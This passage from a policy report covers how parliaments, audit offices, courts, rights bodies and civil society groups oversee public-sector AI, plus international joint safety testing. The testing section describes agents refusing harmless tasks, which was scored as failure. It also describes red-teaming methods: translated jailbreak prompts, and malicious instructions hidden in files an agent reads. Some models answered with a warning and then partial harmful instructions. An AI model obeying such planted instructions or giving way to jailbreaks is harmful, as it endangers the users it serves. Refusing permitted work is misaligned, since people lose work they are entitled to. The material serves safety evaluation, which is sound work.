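| Parliamentary committee | Summon officials and demand documents | Ask each ministry for a list of its AI systems, with costs and error rates | Cannot order a ministry to switch a system off |
| Supreme audit institution | Inspect public bodies' records, contracts and IT | Audit one system that affects many people | Cannot enforce its recommendations |
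| Court | Suspend or quash unlawful acts | Hear a case about a named system | Cannot pick its own cases or write policy |
| Human rights or equality body | Investigate complaints and, in some countries, go to court | Invite complaints about automated refusals | Findings often do not bind anyone |

### Parliaments

Kenya's constitution gives parliamentary committees the High Court's powers to summon witnesses and demand documents. A standing committee, which follows one area of policy permanently, can use these powers as soon as it puts AI on its agenda. The ICT ministry has already acknowledged the missing AI budget to the National Assembly's communications committee, Kihaki reports in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. Members also wanted systems to monitor online abuse in all 47 counties and channels for citizens to report it, according to Kahawatungu.

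The hearing secured no funding, only a promise to seek it with the Treasury and foreign partners. But the ministry committed to dates for its AI policy and bill, so the committee can call the same officials back in January and ask whether the Cabinet has received the policy.

An inquiry goes deeper into one subject, though a government can ignore the result. In 2017 an Australian Senate committee examined "robodebt", an automated scheme that estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income from their annual tax records and demanded money that many of them did not owe. The software did simple arithmetic, but an AI system could harm people in the same way. That June the committee recommended suspending the scheme. The government kept the scheme going for another 29 months, until it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court, and in 2020 promised to repay A$721 million.

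Committees ask better questions when a technical expert has briefed them. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has written short, neutral briefings for legislators since 1989, and Spain's parliament has a newer office whose first subjects included AI in health care. These offices are easily lost to budget cuts, as when the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A small parliament could start with one researcher on loan from a university, who reads a ministry's answers before each hearing and marks the ones that avoid the question.

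### Audit offices

The Netherlands Court of Audit has done the best-known work on government algorithms. In 2021 it published audit criteria covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as access rights, and ethics. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied these criteria to nine systems in use. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had faults including poor control over performance, possible bias and weak protection against unauthorised access. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will happen.

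In 2024 the same office counted AI systems across the central government, and 70 organisations reported 433 of them. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only 5 percent of the 433 appeared in the public register of algorithms. The true number of systems may be higher, because the organisations supplied these figures themselves. The two studies looked at different sets of systems, so they cannot show a trend, but the second shows that a critical audit in 2022 was not enough to make risk assessment routine.

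India's Comptroller and Auditor General has audited an automated system on a far larger scale. Its report on Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, reached parliament in April 2022. Aadhaar gives each resident a number and uses biometric matching software to ensure that nobody gets two. The auditors judged it against the Aadhaar law, its regulations and the identity authority's own procedures and contracts. They found that the authority had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019, or about 145 a day over the scheme's first nine years. They also criticised the authority for issuing numbers to children under five without biometrics that could tell them apart.

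The duplicates come to about 0.04 percent of the roughly 1.25 billion numbers issued by then. That rate is low, but it includes only the duplicates that somebody noticed. The auditors could establish this from contracts and cancellation records, without studying how the matching software worked. An audit office with no AI specialist can do the same, and instead of inventing its own method it can use the joint guide to auditing machine learning published by the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom.

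Most audit offices can follow public money but have no right to inspect a private bank's credit model. A foreign supplier may also refuse to let auditors see its software, which is another reason to require access for auditors in the purchase contract.

### The Kenyan petition

Kenya's constitution lets anyone ask the High Court to protect a right that is under threat, including on behalf of the public. Three activists, John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro, used this provision in the town of Kerugoya to sue the minister and the principal secretary for ICT, according to Citizen Digital's *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*. They asked the court to bar the state from deploying high-risk AI and order it to publish a draft national policy.

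Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent* reports the petitioners' argument that the government was using AI in public services, policing and health care without adequate safeguards, which threatened rights to privacy, equality and fair administrative action. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 did not provide those safeguards, they said, because it has no specific rules on explaining automated decisions or assessing high-risk systems before use. They also complained that no institution had the expertise, independence and authority to oversee AI, and warned of fabricated videos before the August 2027 election.

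On 5 February 2026, Justice Edward Muriithi certified the case as urgent but refused to halt deployments before hearing the other side, because the order would have been so broad. He set a hearing for 19 February, according to Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya* (2026). iAfrica (2026) dates the ruling to 6 February. It is unclear what happened at the hearing.

Whitehead reports that in November the High Court gave the government and Parliament until 13 May 2027 to finalise a legal and policy framework for AI. Whitehead does not name the case, which is probably the Kerugoya petition but may be another one. No other outlet seems to have reported the deadline. Anyone planning around it should first get the judgment from the court, since its exact wording determines what the state has to produce.

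If the ministry starts its own bill in January as planned, it will have little more than four months. Senator Nyamu's bill needed more than seven months just to get from publication to a committee report. The Cabinet could adopt a policy by May, but a finished statute looks unlikely.

### What a court can and cannot compel

If the deadline passes, the court can declare that the state has violated the constitution, and it can punish an official who disobeys a clear order, but it cannot make legislators vote for a bill. Kenya's courts faced this limit with a rule that no more than two-thirds of the members of an elected body may be of the same gender. Parliament missed the deadline to pass a law implementing the rule and then failed to comply with court orders. In September 2020 the chief justice took the last step the constitution provides and advised the president to dissolve Parliament.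 The president did not, and Parliament served out its term. This procedure covers only laws that the constitution requires by a set date, which do not include an AI law.

Kenyan judges have been more forceful when a petition challenges something specific. The High Court suspended an automated system for traffic fines, for example, without having to decide whether AI in general was dangerous. JURIST's *High Court suspends automated traffic fines system, testing due process rights* argues that the system might have reduced corruption by giving police less discretion, but could also have punished drivers immediately and left them to prove their innocence afterwards.

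A court can also order a government to publish documents. On 26 November 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi ruled on a quarantine facility that the government was building at a Kenyan air base for Americans exposed to Ebola. She gave the state 45 days to publish its agreement with the United States, its approvals and its safety assessments, as Pulse Kenya's *High Court halts operations at Laikipia Ebola Quarantine facility* (2026) reports. Work must stop until the court has checked that the government complied. A similar order could require a ministry to publish its contract and test results for a welfare algorithm.

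Another judgment from that day shows the risk of creating an AI office too quickly. Justice R. E. Aburili quashed the president's executive order creating seven state departments. The government could not show that it had consulted the public or produce any analysis of the departments' workload and cost. An office like Torvia's would at least have a written estimate of its workload to show a judge. allAfrica's *Court Declares Creation of Seven State Departments Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the court's order takes effect automatically after six months unless the government repeats the process properly. This makes the ruling easier to enforce, because the court does not need the government's cooperation when the time runs out. However, the remedy requires an existing act to quash, so it cannot be used where the problem is the lack of an AI law.

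Petitions about what might happen are much weaker. Justice David Mburu dismissed a challenge to remarks by President Ruto about restricting foreign traders, because the petitioner could not show that officials had enforced the restrictions against anyone (Radio Generation's *Why court dismissed petition against Ruto’s foreign traders announcement*). A petition about an AI system should therefore name the system, the body that runs it and, if possible, a person it has harmed.

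### Human rights and equality bodies

An equality body can often bring such a case under ordinary discrimination law, without an AI law. In Finland, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for an online purchase, although he had no record of missed payments. It had scored him using statistics about people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence, and would have given him the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to a tribunal, which prohibited the practice in 2018, backed by a conditional fine of €100,000. To bring the case, the ombudsman needed to know which facts went into the score.

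Rights bodies can also rule on the conduct of foreign technology companies. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm for showing job advertisements discriminated by gender. The institute's findings are not binding, so Meta, Facebook's owner, did not have to change anything.

Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives an extra power to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies. The power covers high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and welfare decisions.

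1. The body can demand any documentation that the Act requires, in a language and format it can use, when it needs the documents for its work. It must tell the market surveillance authority about the request.
2. If the documents do not settle whether someone broke the law, the body can ask that authority to organise a technical test of the system.
3. The authority must run the test within a reasonable time and involve the body closely.

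In the second step, someone else has to test the software, which answers the usual complaint that a rights body cannot do so itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that these bodies request documents through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from companies, so a body should check the Act's amended text before drafting its first request.

No body is publicly known to have used Article 77. Governments had until 2 November 2024 to list the bodies that hold the power, and several were late. Ireland named nine, including its human rights commission and its ombudsman for children. The bigger problem is that most of the documents fall under the high-risk duties, which have been postponed, so for now there may be little to ask for. Meanwhile, a body can collect complaints and agree with the market surveillance authority on who would pay for a test.

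Outside the EU, a rights body can join a case that others have brought. In November 2025 Kenya's High Court combined six petitions against a new cybercrime law, suspended the disputed provisions and admitted the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights to the proceedings, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court consolidates six petitions*. The following July the court struck down a government committee's power to block websites, according to *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026) by ARTICLE 19, a free speech organisation that was one of the groups behind the challenge. The suspension had kept that power out of use for the eight months before the judgment.

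### Too little skill, too late?

A fair criticism of judges, legislators and ombudsmen is that they know little about AI and usually act after the damage is done. Their lack of skill is a smaller problem than their lateness, because the Finnish tribunal, the Indian auditors and the Kenyan judges mostly asked for things that a careful non-specialist can check, such as which data a lender used or whether a ministry had done an assessment. However, a court that relies on such checks may leave an inaccurate system in place if its paperwork is excellent. These bodies would also be of little use for judging whether a new frontier model can build a weapon.

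The delay in stopping harm is harder to excuse. Robodebt ran for more than two years after the Senate committee had described its faults, and Kenyan judges granted less relief to people who sued before anyone was hurt. Audit offices are the exception, since they can examine a system before it harms anyone.

The independence of these bodies still matters a lot, because the officials who run a faulty system have strong reasons to defend it. *Legal standing*, the right to bring a case, matters a lot too, and technical institutes normally lack it. An institute that finds a fault in the welfare ministry's software can write to the minister, but an equality body in some countries can also sue.

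Torvia's audit office can borrow the data protection authority's evaluator for 20 days a year to audit one system the authority has no time to review. The evaluator explains the error rates, and the auditors present them to a parliamentary committee that can summon the minister. For the review of the authority's own powers after three years, the audit office should hire a university statistician instead.

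## Building oversight roles in civil society organisations

Courts and equality bodies mostly wait for someone to bring them a case. In Buenos Aires, a small association of lawyers and technologists called ODIA sued over the city's face recognition system in 2020, and CELS, a larger human rights organisation, joined the suit. Court-appointed experts inspected the system only because of this case. A judge suspended the system in April 2022, and that September another judge ruled that the city's use of it was unconstitutional. Groups like these can start work without a statute or a minister's consent, but they depend for money, evidence and access on people who have no obligation to provide them.

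### Six functions and their conflicts

| Function | What a small team can produce | What it needs most | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting incidents | Verified case files and a public count | The trust of people who were harmed | Campaigning, if publicity exposes those people |
| Testing systems | Error rates and examples of failures | Technical skill | Paid work for the system's supplier |
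| Advising officials | Comments on draft rules, private briefings | The officials' confidence | Suing the same ministry |
| Bringing legal cases | Complaints and petitions | A lawyer and usually an affected person | Advising the defendant |
| Training regulators | Courses and checklists | Experienced teachers | Money from companies the regulators supervise |
| Campaigning | Press work and public pressure | Supporters | Testing, if the group hides results that don't help the campaign |

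The conflict between advising a ministry and suing it is the hardest to manage. An adviser may see a draft contract in confidence, and the ministry will not expect its contents to appear in a court filing. Even if the organisation never uses the draft, the ministry's lawyers can accuse it of doing so. A large organisation might separate the two teams, but in a group of ten people each team would hear about the other's work. Two groups can instead divide the work, with one advising and the other going to court.

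Documenting incidents helps organisations bring court cases, because a good case file contains much of what a lawyer needs, provided the person concerned agreed to its use in court.

### What existing groups have done

The Global Center on AI Governance works mainly on research and training, with a focus on Africa. According to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), its team of 13 produced more than 45 publications in a year and received 16 appointments to advisory bodies and academic posts. The team also gathered more than 100,000 data points for an index that compares how countries govern AI.

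The centre measures its influence largely by citations and counts 97 independent sources that cite its work. The governments of Australia and New Zealand have referred to the index. Anyone can check a citation, but a citation doesn't show that a government changed a rule or stopped using a system. The appointments are better evidence of access, because outside bodies made them, though several of the academic ones are honorary.

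The centre also leads the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. The partners launched it on 28 September 2025, according to *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (University of Cape Town, 2025). Britain's Foreign Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) fund it. IDRC describes the Hub as the twelfth lab in a network at African public universities and the first to focus on policy and governance.

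The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* promises tools for detecting risks in several African languages, open research, and training for students and policymakers, but does not give the size of the grant. For comparison, another African lab has C$1,977,900 over four years, or about C$494,000 a year, according to IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)*. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists places for 15 honours students (a one-year postgraduate degree in South Africa), four master's students and one doctoral student. Applications for a master's fellowship in AI governance and harm mapping had closed by late August 2026, according to the UCT AI Initiative. The Hub is therefore recruiting, but its effect on policy has so far only been promised, and the organisations that vouch for it also fund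 or run it.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Its five founders include the Global Center and Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) has a transcript of the launch, where the network announced five projects for its first year:

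- tests of how well models perform in different languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- work on public procurement, so that buyers can use the network's test results
- better evaluation methods, with a study of AI's effects on jobs
- evaluations of whether language models help doctors and other health workers

The Global Center counts 15 members and calls the network civil society-led, though one member is the AI lab of Cognizant, a large American IT services company. An Indian official said at the launch that his team had discussed the concept with Digital Futures Lab months earlier. Microsoft promised infrastructure investment and data, according to Digital Watch. Such supporters can give the network access that other groups lack, but it may have to publish bad results about them. Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre at IIT Madras is a founder,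 wanted the several AI safety networks starting at the same time to coordinate instead of competing.

Three months later, Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) reported no results from the five projects. It announced another project, a report on AI safety in the Global South, due before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland.

An organisation's political influence is harder to verify than its publications. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a study by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, credits Brazilian organisations with successfully resisting a light-touch AI bill that industry favoured. But CIVICUS is sympathetic to the campaigners, and the stricter bill that legislators took up instead had not become law when the study appeared.

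Data Privacy Brasil, a research group, has helped other organisations get started. With Paradigm Initiative and India's Aapti Institute, it chooses recipients for a fund that supports short research and advocacy projects in the Global South. The second round attracted more than 80 proposals, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Datafication and Democracy Fund awards new round of Global South projects*. The group reports that five earlier recipients in Africa, India and Latin America have presented preliminary results. It is too early to know whether those results changed anything.

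India's Internet Freedom Foundation, which relies on donations from Indians, maps the country's face recognition projects on a public website. In 2022, Delhi's police told the foundation in reply to a right-to-information request that they treated a similarity score above 80 percent as a match. The disclosure did not stop the police from using the technology, but it gave lawyers and journalists a specific practice to challenge.

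In the Netherlands, a coalition of privacy and legal groups sued over SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using the system. The Slovenian group Danes je nov dan claims a smaller success, a commitment to create a public register of AI systems, though the commitment alone doesn't show that the register is in use. CIVICUS cites the group's own account of this commitment.

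The effects that outsiders can confirm come mostly from court cases about one named system. Litigation may seem to work better than advice only because judgments are public and ministers seldom credit the advisers whose advice they take.

### Creating the role

An organisation should give a new desk one function at first. For a group without an AI specialist, documenting incidents is usually the best choice, because it does not require a developer's cooperation. Testing is harder to start. A Nigerian respondent to the CIVICUS survey said that the country lacks experts who can audit proprietary systems, so groups there cannot credibly challenge the organisations that use them.

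The board then adopts written terms of only a page or two. They should state which systems and harms the desk covers and when the board will review the desk. They should let the head of the desk decide what to publish after a lawyer has checked it. Fundraisers should not make that decision, because they have a reason to delay reports that would annoy donors. If the group also advises officials, the terms should bar it from advising any body that the desk is investigating.

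The desk needs a procedure for evidence before it takes its first case. Staff save the original letter or screenshot, record who supplied it and when, and keep an untouched copy. They store names separately from case notes, and ask each person whether the desk may publish the case, pass it to a regulator or use it in court. Staff can give each file one of three labels: *reported* if it rests on one person's account, *supported* if documents back it up, and *confirmed* if the responsible body or a second independent source agrees. A published count should include only supported and confirmed cases.

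A lawyer should check three risks at the start. Publishing an accusation can lead to a defamation suit, holding people's welfare records brings duties under data protection law, and probing a live system without permission may be a crime. The desk should also give the ministry or company ten working days to respond before publishing. This catches mistakes, and the response may confirm the case.

Whether a civil society organisation should accept a company's money depends on the organisation's function. A group that tests a company's systems or sues the company should take nothing from it, including free model credits. Funding for training is less clear-cut. Google commissioned the Global Center to produce, among other things, a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, which may have to investigate Google. Meta commissioned a report on AI governance. The centre's annual report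 openly describes both commissions but lists the companies as partners, not funders. There is no sign that either company influenced the content. Still, a regulator would have more reason to trust the training if it had chosen the curriculum itself and could see what the company had paid.

Government money raises the same problem when it comes from a ministry under review. The simplest protection is to publish every grant and contract with its amount and purpose, and to let funders see reports only when everyone else does.

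Standing takes civil society organisations the longest to gain, and answering an open call is one way to seek it. *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (Tewari, 2026) invited people working on concrete AI policy proposals to join international working groups. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and civil society groups, launched MAP-AI in 2025 with a research centre at National Law University Delhi (Sengupta, 2026, *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*). A place in a working group brings contacts, but it doesn't oblige any government to reply.

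A seat on an advisory council is only somewhat better, because the minister can ignore the council or stop convening it. Government-designated consumer groups in Britain have a stronger power, because they can send a regulator a "super-complaint" about a market and the regulator must respond within 90 days. EU law lets approved consumer organisations bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act. In a country with neither power, a group can ask a regulator to sign a short agreement to answer each documented complaint by a fixed date.

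### Funders, laws and closed doors

Only 17 percent of respondents to the CIVICUS survey worked for organisations that try to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third of respondents wanted to do such work. They named lack of money and skills, hostile politics and secrecy as the main obstacles.

Money is scarce partly because it comes from so few funders. The Global Center lists seven, six of them foreign, and Canada's IDRC and the British Foreign Office together support its three main projects. Britain is cutting its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. The centre has other supporters, but a general aid cut by Britain or Canada could hurt all three projects at once.

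Some governments also restrict foreign funding. Since 2020, India has forbidden groups that receive foreign grants from passing them on to other organisations, which makes it hard for one member of a network to hold a grant for the rest. Georgia has required government approval for foreign grants since April 2025, and El Salvador adopted a 30 percent tax on foreign funding the following month. An organiser should check these rules before writing a budget. A group can avoid them by relying on domestic donations, as the Internet Freedom Foundation does, but one that documents errors in welfare software may struggle to find enough donors in a poor country.

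Funders influence what civil society organisations work on, as well as how much they can do. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that in India there is plenty of money for building safety institutes or helping the government write rules, but none for arguing that the police or welfare offices should not use AI at all. This is one person's experience, and a funder may reasonably prefer projects that officials will listen to. But if she is right, no one in India is funding investigations into whether a public body needs an AI system.

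Grants can also be too short for the work. For example, a research group at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg leads a project on AI and digital governance in the Global South (AI4D's *AI and digital governance*). The project has C$134,000 for 12 months (IDRC's *AI and digital governance*), which is long enough for a study but not for a court case. Funds like the one Data Privacy Brasil helps run let people in the Global South choose which projects to support, although these funds still need donors.

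Secrecy was an obstacle for many of the surveyed groups. Forty-five percent said that organisations do not disclose when and how they use AI, and 38 percent said that developers do not explain how their systems work. In Argentina, several organisations filed information requests about a new government unit that uses AI to monitor social media, among other tasks, and got no answer. Verma added that Indian officials call almost everything AI, including what turned out to be a thermal imaging system. A desk can partly get around this secrecy by collecting purchase notices and the letters that people receive. It should also publish a list of unanswered requests, which a committee or court can use.

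In some countries the work is too dangerous to do openly. Respondents feared that their government would shut down or intimidate a group that criticised its surveillance systems, and one respondent in Afghanistan avoids AI advocacy for security reasons. People in these countries might send evidence to a trusted organisation abroad, but only if it can keep their names confidential.

### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

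Critics accuse AI safety organisations of drawing attention away from people whom AI is already harming. At a Brookings event (2025), a speaker concerned with the Pacific said the AI safety movement had important goals but had failed by "ignoring present harms and chasing undefined futures", and pointed to data centres that use up water and power. Verma's account of Indian funding gives this criticism some support, but she contrasts cooperating with AI projects and opposing them, rather than present and future harms. A group that opposes police use of AI can also worry about extinction.

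The best evidence against the charge that existential risk distracts from immediate harms comes from the University of Zurich. In three survey experiments with about 10,800 people, researchers showed some participants headlines about existential risk. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. Public concern therefore does not seem to be fixed. A small organisation's money and staff time are fixed, though. The experiments also did not study funders or ministers, so the charge could still be right about them.

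A desk that documents incidents can avoid much of this competition, because it can use the same form to record an unfair welfare decision and an AI agent that entered a hospital's network. The competition still arises when someone proposes to spend half the desk's year on risks that have produced no cases yet. A larger organisation might do that work with separate funding.

### A two-person desk in Torvia

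Suppose a digital rights group in Torvia creates a desk to document harm from systems that public bodies use. The data protection authority can review only about four such systems a year, and the desk's files can help it choose which ones. The IDRC project's C$134,000, a little under US$100,000, gives a rough idea of the cost. The figures below are invented and are in US dollars.

| Item | Cost |
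|---|---|
| Head of the desk, full-time | $32,000 |
| Caseworker, full-time | $26,000 |
| Outside lawyer, part-time | $8,000 |
| Technical reviewer, 15 days | $4,500 |
| Secure storage, equipment and software | $5,000 |
| Travel within Torvia and interpreters | $6,000 |
| Reserve for legal threats | $5,000 |
| Rent, accounting and other overheads | $9,500 |
| **Total** | **$96,000** |

The group raises $40,000 from a foreign foundation, $30,000 from a Torvian one and $26,000 from its own supporters. If the foreign foundation withdrew, the remaining $56,000 would cover the head, the lawyer, the storage and the legal reserve, with $6,000 left for overheads. The group would lose its caseworker but could keep its promises to people whose cases were already open.

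Two people have 380 working days a year between them. They expect to receive 60 reports and allow half a day to check each, which takes 30 days. Developing 20 of them into full case files at five days each takes 100 days, and 20 information requests at two days each take 40. Two public reports take 80 days. Fundraising and meetings with officials take 40 days each, leaving 50 for training, security and administration.

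| By the end of | What the desk should have produced | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Terms and money rules that the board has adopted; an intake form that the lawyer has checked; agreements with two legal aid clinics; ten information requests | No affected person has contacted the desk |
| Month 6 | Eight case files with supporting documents; a public list of answered, refused and overdue requests; a short report on one system, with the ministry's response | Staff have spent more days at conferences than on cases |
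| Month 12 | Twenty case files; a second report; three complaints to the data protection authority; a written agreement on when the authority will reply; money for the next year | No public body has answered a complaint or a report |

The legal aid clinics matter more than a website, because someone who has lost a benefit will probably go to a clinic without knowing that software was involved. The desk can teach clinic staff to notice signs of an automated decision, such as identical wording in several refusal letters.

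The desk cannot estimate how often a system makes mistakes from twenty files, because people who complain are not a random sample. It should therefore describe what went wrong in each case and leave estimating the error rate to the authority, which can demand the ministry's records. If only three good cases arrive by month six, the desk should ask the clinics whether people know the desk exists before concluding that Torvia's systems work well.

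## Sharing capacity between countries

Torvia's two officials can review welfare software, but they do not have time to also test new frontier models, write training courses and follow attacks on other countries. Officials in dozens of other small states have the same problem, and much of this work would be identical in each country.

### What to share and what to keep

| Task | Share or keep | Reason |
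|---|---|---|
| Evaluating frontier models | Share | Every country gets the same model, so ten separate tests mostly repeat each other |
| Training | Share | A country with two specialists cannot fill a class |
| Translating test sets | Share with countries that use the language | Kenya and Tanzania can use the same Kiswahili prompts after a local check |
| Threat information | Share | An attack on one country warns others that run the same software |
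| Legal powers | Keep | An inspector's authority comes from national law |
| Incident contact | Keep | Whoever answers must know which hospital to call and who may take its system offline |
| Protecting infrastructure | Keep | Power and telecoms companies answer to their own government, and so do the people who can repair the damage |

Countries can share legal powers only by giving up some of their own. EU members have done this under the AI Act, which gives the European Commission sole power to supervise general-purpose models and leaves national authorities to oversee most other AI systems.

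### Three joint tests

The International Network has published three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The Americans compared its performance in 14 languages and found it much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

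The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated 699 English prompts from three existing test sets into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades.

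Both models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili and four other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The automatic grader disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 percent of the time in six of the ten languages. The results come from a single run per language, and most languages had few reviewers.

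Britain led a separate cybersecurity test of Mistral Large, using one public benchmark and one from France. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported lessons about method but no scores. The most practical lesson was that agreeing on software and prompts at the start saved time compared with the pilot.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Britain led the part on cyberattacks, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two unnamed models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked openly for help with fraud. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. Others were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

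In the fraud and leakage part, the larger model passed 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These scores overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. With 156 tasks, a score of 46 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

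The two models used as automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and language, and were usually too lenient. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that tests models in a language with little training data should therefore have native speakers check the grades.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by October 2026. That July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) released a guide. It covers automated evaluations and their limitations because new evaluators will probably start with this type of evaluation.

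### What the smaller members contributed

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, which tested agents, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, about 6 percent of the set. Among the members not leading the exercise, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks.

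Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and set the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises, or having a right to repeat the tests later. They found no record of Canada running a model either, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. France, for instance, tried a different grading prompt on a model it hosted.

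They conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not make a country able to evaluate models independently. The records only partly support this, since the published reports may leave out some of what members did, and Canada may have chosen its role. The second exercise's prompts are also public and both its models are open-weight, so Kenya could repeat that test if it had the computing power. The agent test would be harder to repeat because the report does not name the models.

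The proposed remedy is sensible in any case. Each member would get direct access to the models, lead work on at least one type of harm, and be free to publish separately and keep using the shared tools.

Torvia is not a member, but it can use the Network's public prompts and methods. Translating the 699 prompts into its minority language would take about 70 hours, or nine working days, at six minutes per prompt. Torvia could then offer the translation to Singapore for a future exercise. The Network has already tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member, so Torvia may not need to be a member for its language to be included.

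### Regional bodies

The EU has the strongest legal basis for sharing capacity, because the AI Act binds all its members. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. The Act sets up a panel of up to 60 independent experts whom national authorities can ask for help with enforcement, possibly for a fee. A small member such as Malta can get expert help on one case without hiring a specialist permanently. The Act also provides for shared testing centres, but the EU's new evaluation capacity should start operating in 2027, so help with testing may be limited until then.

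ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, works by consensus and has no binding AI law. Its 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics, which it extended to generative AI in 2025, is voluntary. In October 2025 its leaders backed an AI safety network that Malaysia had proposed, but it is unclear what staff or money the network has. Cooperation on cybersecurity is more developed. Singapore hosts a regional computer emergency response team and agreed to pay its costs, about $10 million over ten years. ASEAN can give a small member guidance and warnings about cyberattacks, but no power over AI developers.

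The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 does not bind the AU's 55 members either. It calls for technical safety standards, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and a group of experts on AI and peace, which the AU has since appointed. Progress on the rest of the strategy depends mainly on what governments choose to do and fund. A small African state can use the strategy to justify a national policy, and can try to negotiate with technology companies alongside its neighbours. A binding treaty could take much longer. The AU adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but ratification was so slow that the convention did not enter into force until 2023.

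### The African Agenda for AI Safety

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) make the fullest proposal for a continental institute in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They group AI risks in Africa under malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society. Under malicious use they describe false audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, scams in Ghana that imitate relatives to steal mobile money, and police use of face recognition in countries that tolerate little opposition. They also include dependence on American and Chinese technology companies here. Malfunctions include unreliable or biased answers from models trained mainly on European and American data, and loan software that rejects applicants because of biased records. The wider effects include lost call-centre jobs, discarded computer hardware and data centres that use scarce water.

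Some of this evidence is weak. The paper cites about 840 million cyber threats in Kenya in the last three months of 2024, but does not separate out those that involved AI or caused harm. The evidence of limited government activity is better, though old. Using data from November 2021 to November 2023, the Global Center on AI Governance found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries in its index.

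Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

1. Governments should base AI safety policy on human rights and protect the people most exposed to harm.
2. Africa should have its own AI safety institute.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach people about AI and its risks.
4. An early warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
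5. The African Union should hold an annual forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years. The forum would also negotiate jointly with technology companies.

A shared African institute would test models developed in Africa, study risks on the continent, help national regulators and represent African priorities abroad. The main argument for sharing one is that Africa hosts less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for any African group to run large automated tests of frontier models. This is a good reason to share computing, but the proposal doesn't name a host country, a budget or a legal form, so a finance minister cannot tell what joining would cost or who would control the institute.

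The nearest thing to the institute so far is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in Cape Town, which has British and Canadian funding. Several authors of the agenda work for the organisations that run or fund the Hub, so their proposal has at least helped to describe work they were ready to do. But the Hub is a university project without a mandate from African governments. Kenya has its own institute, with a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has dedicated computing. (Two of them also co-wrote the agenda.)

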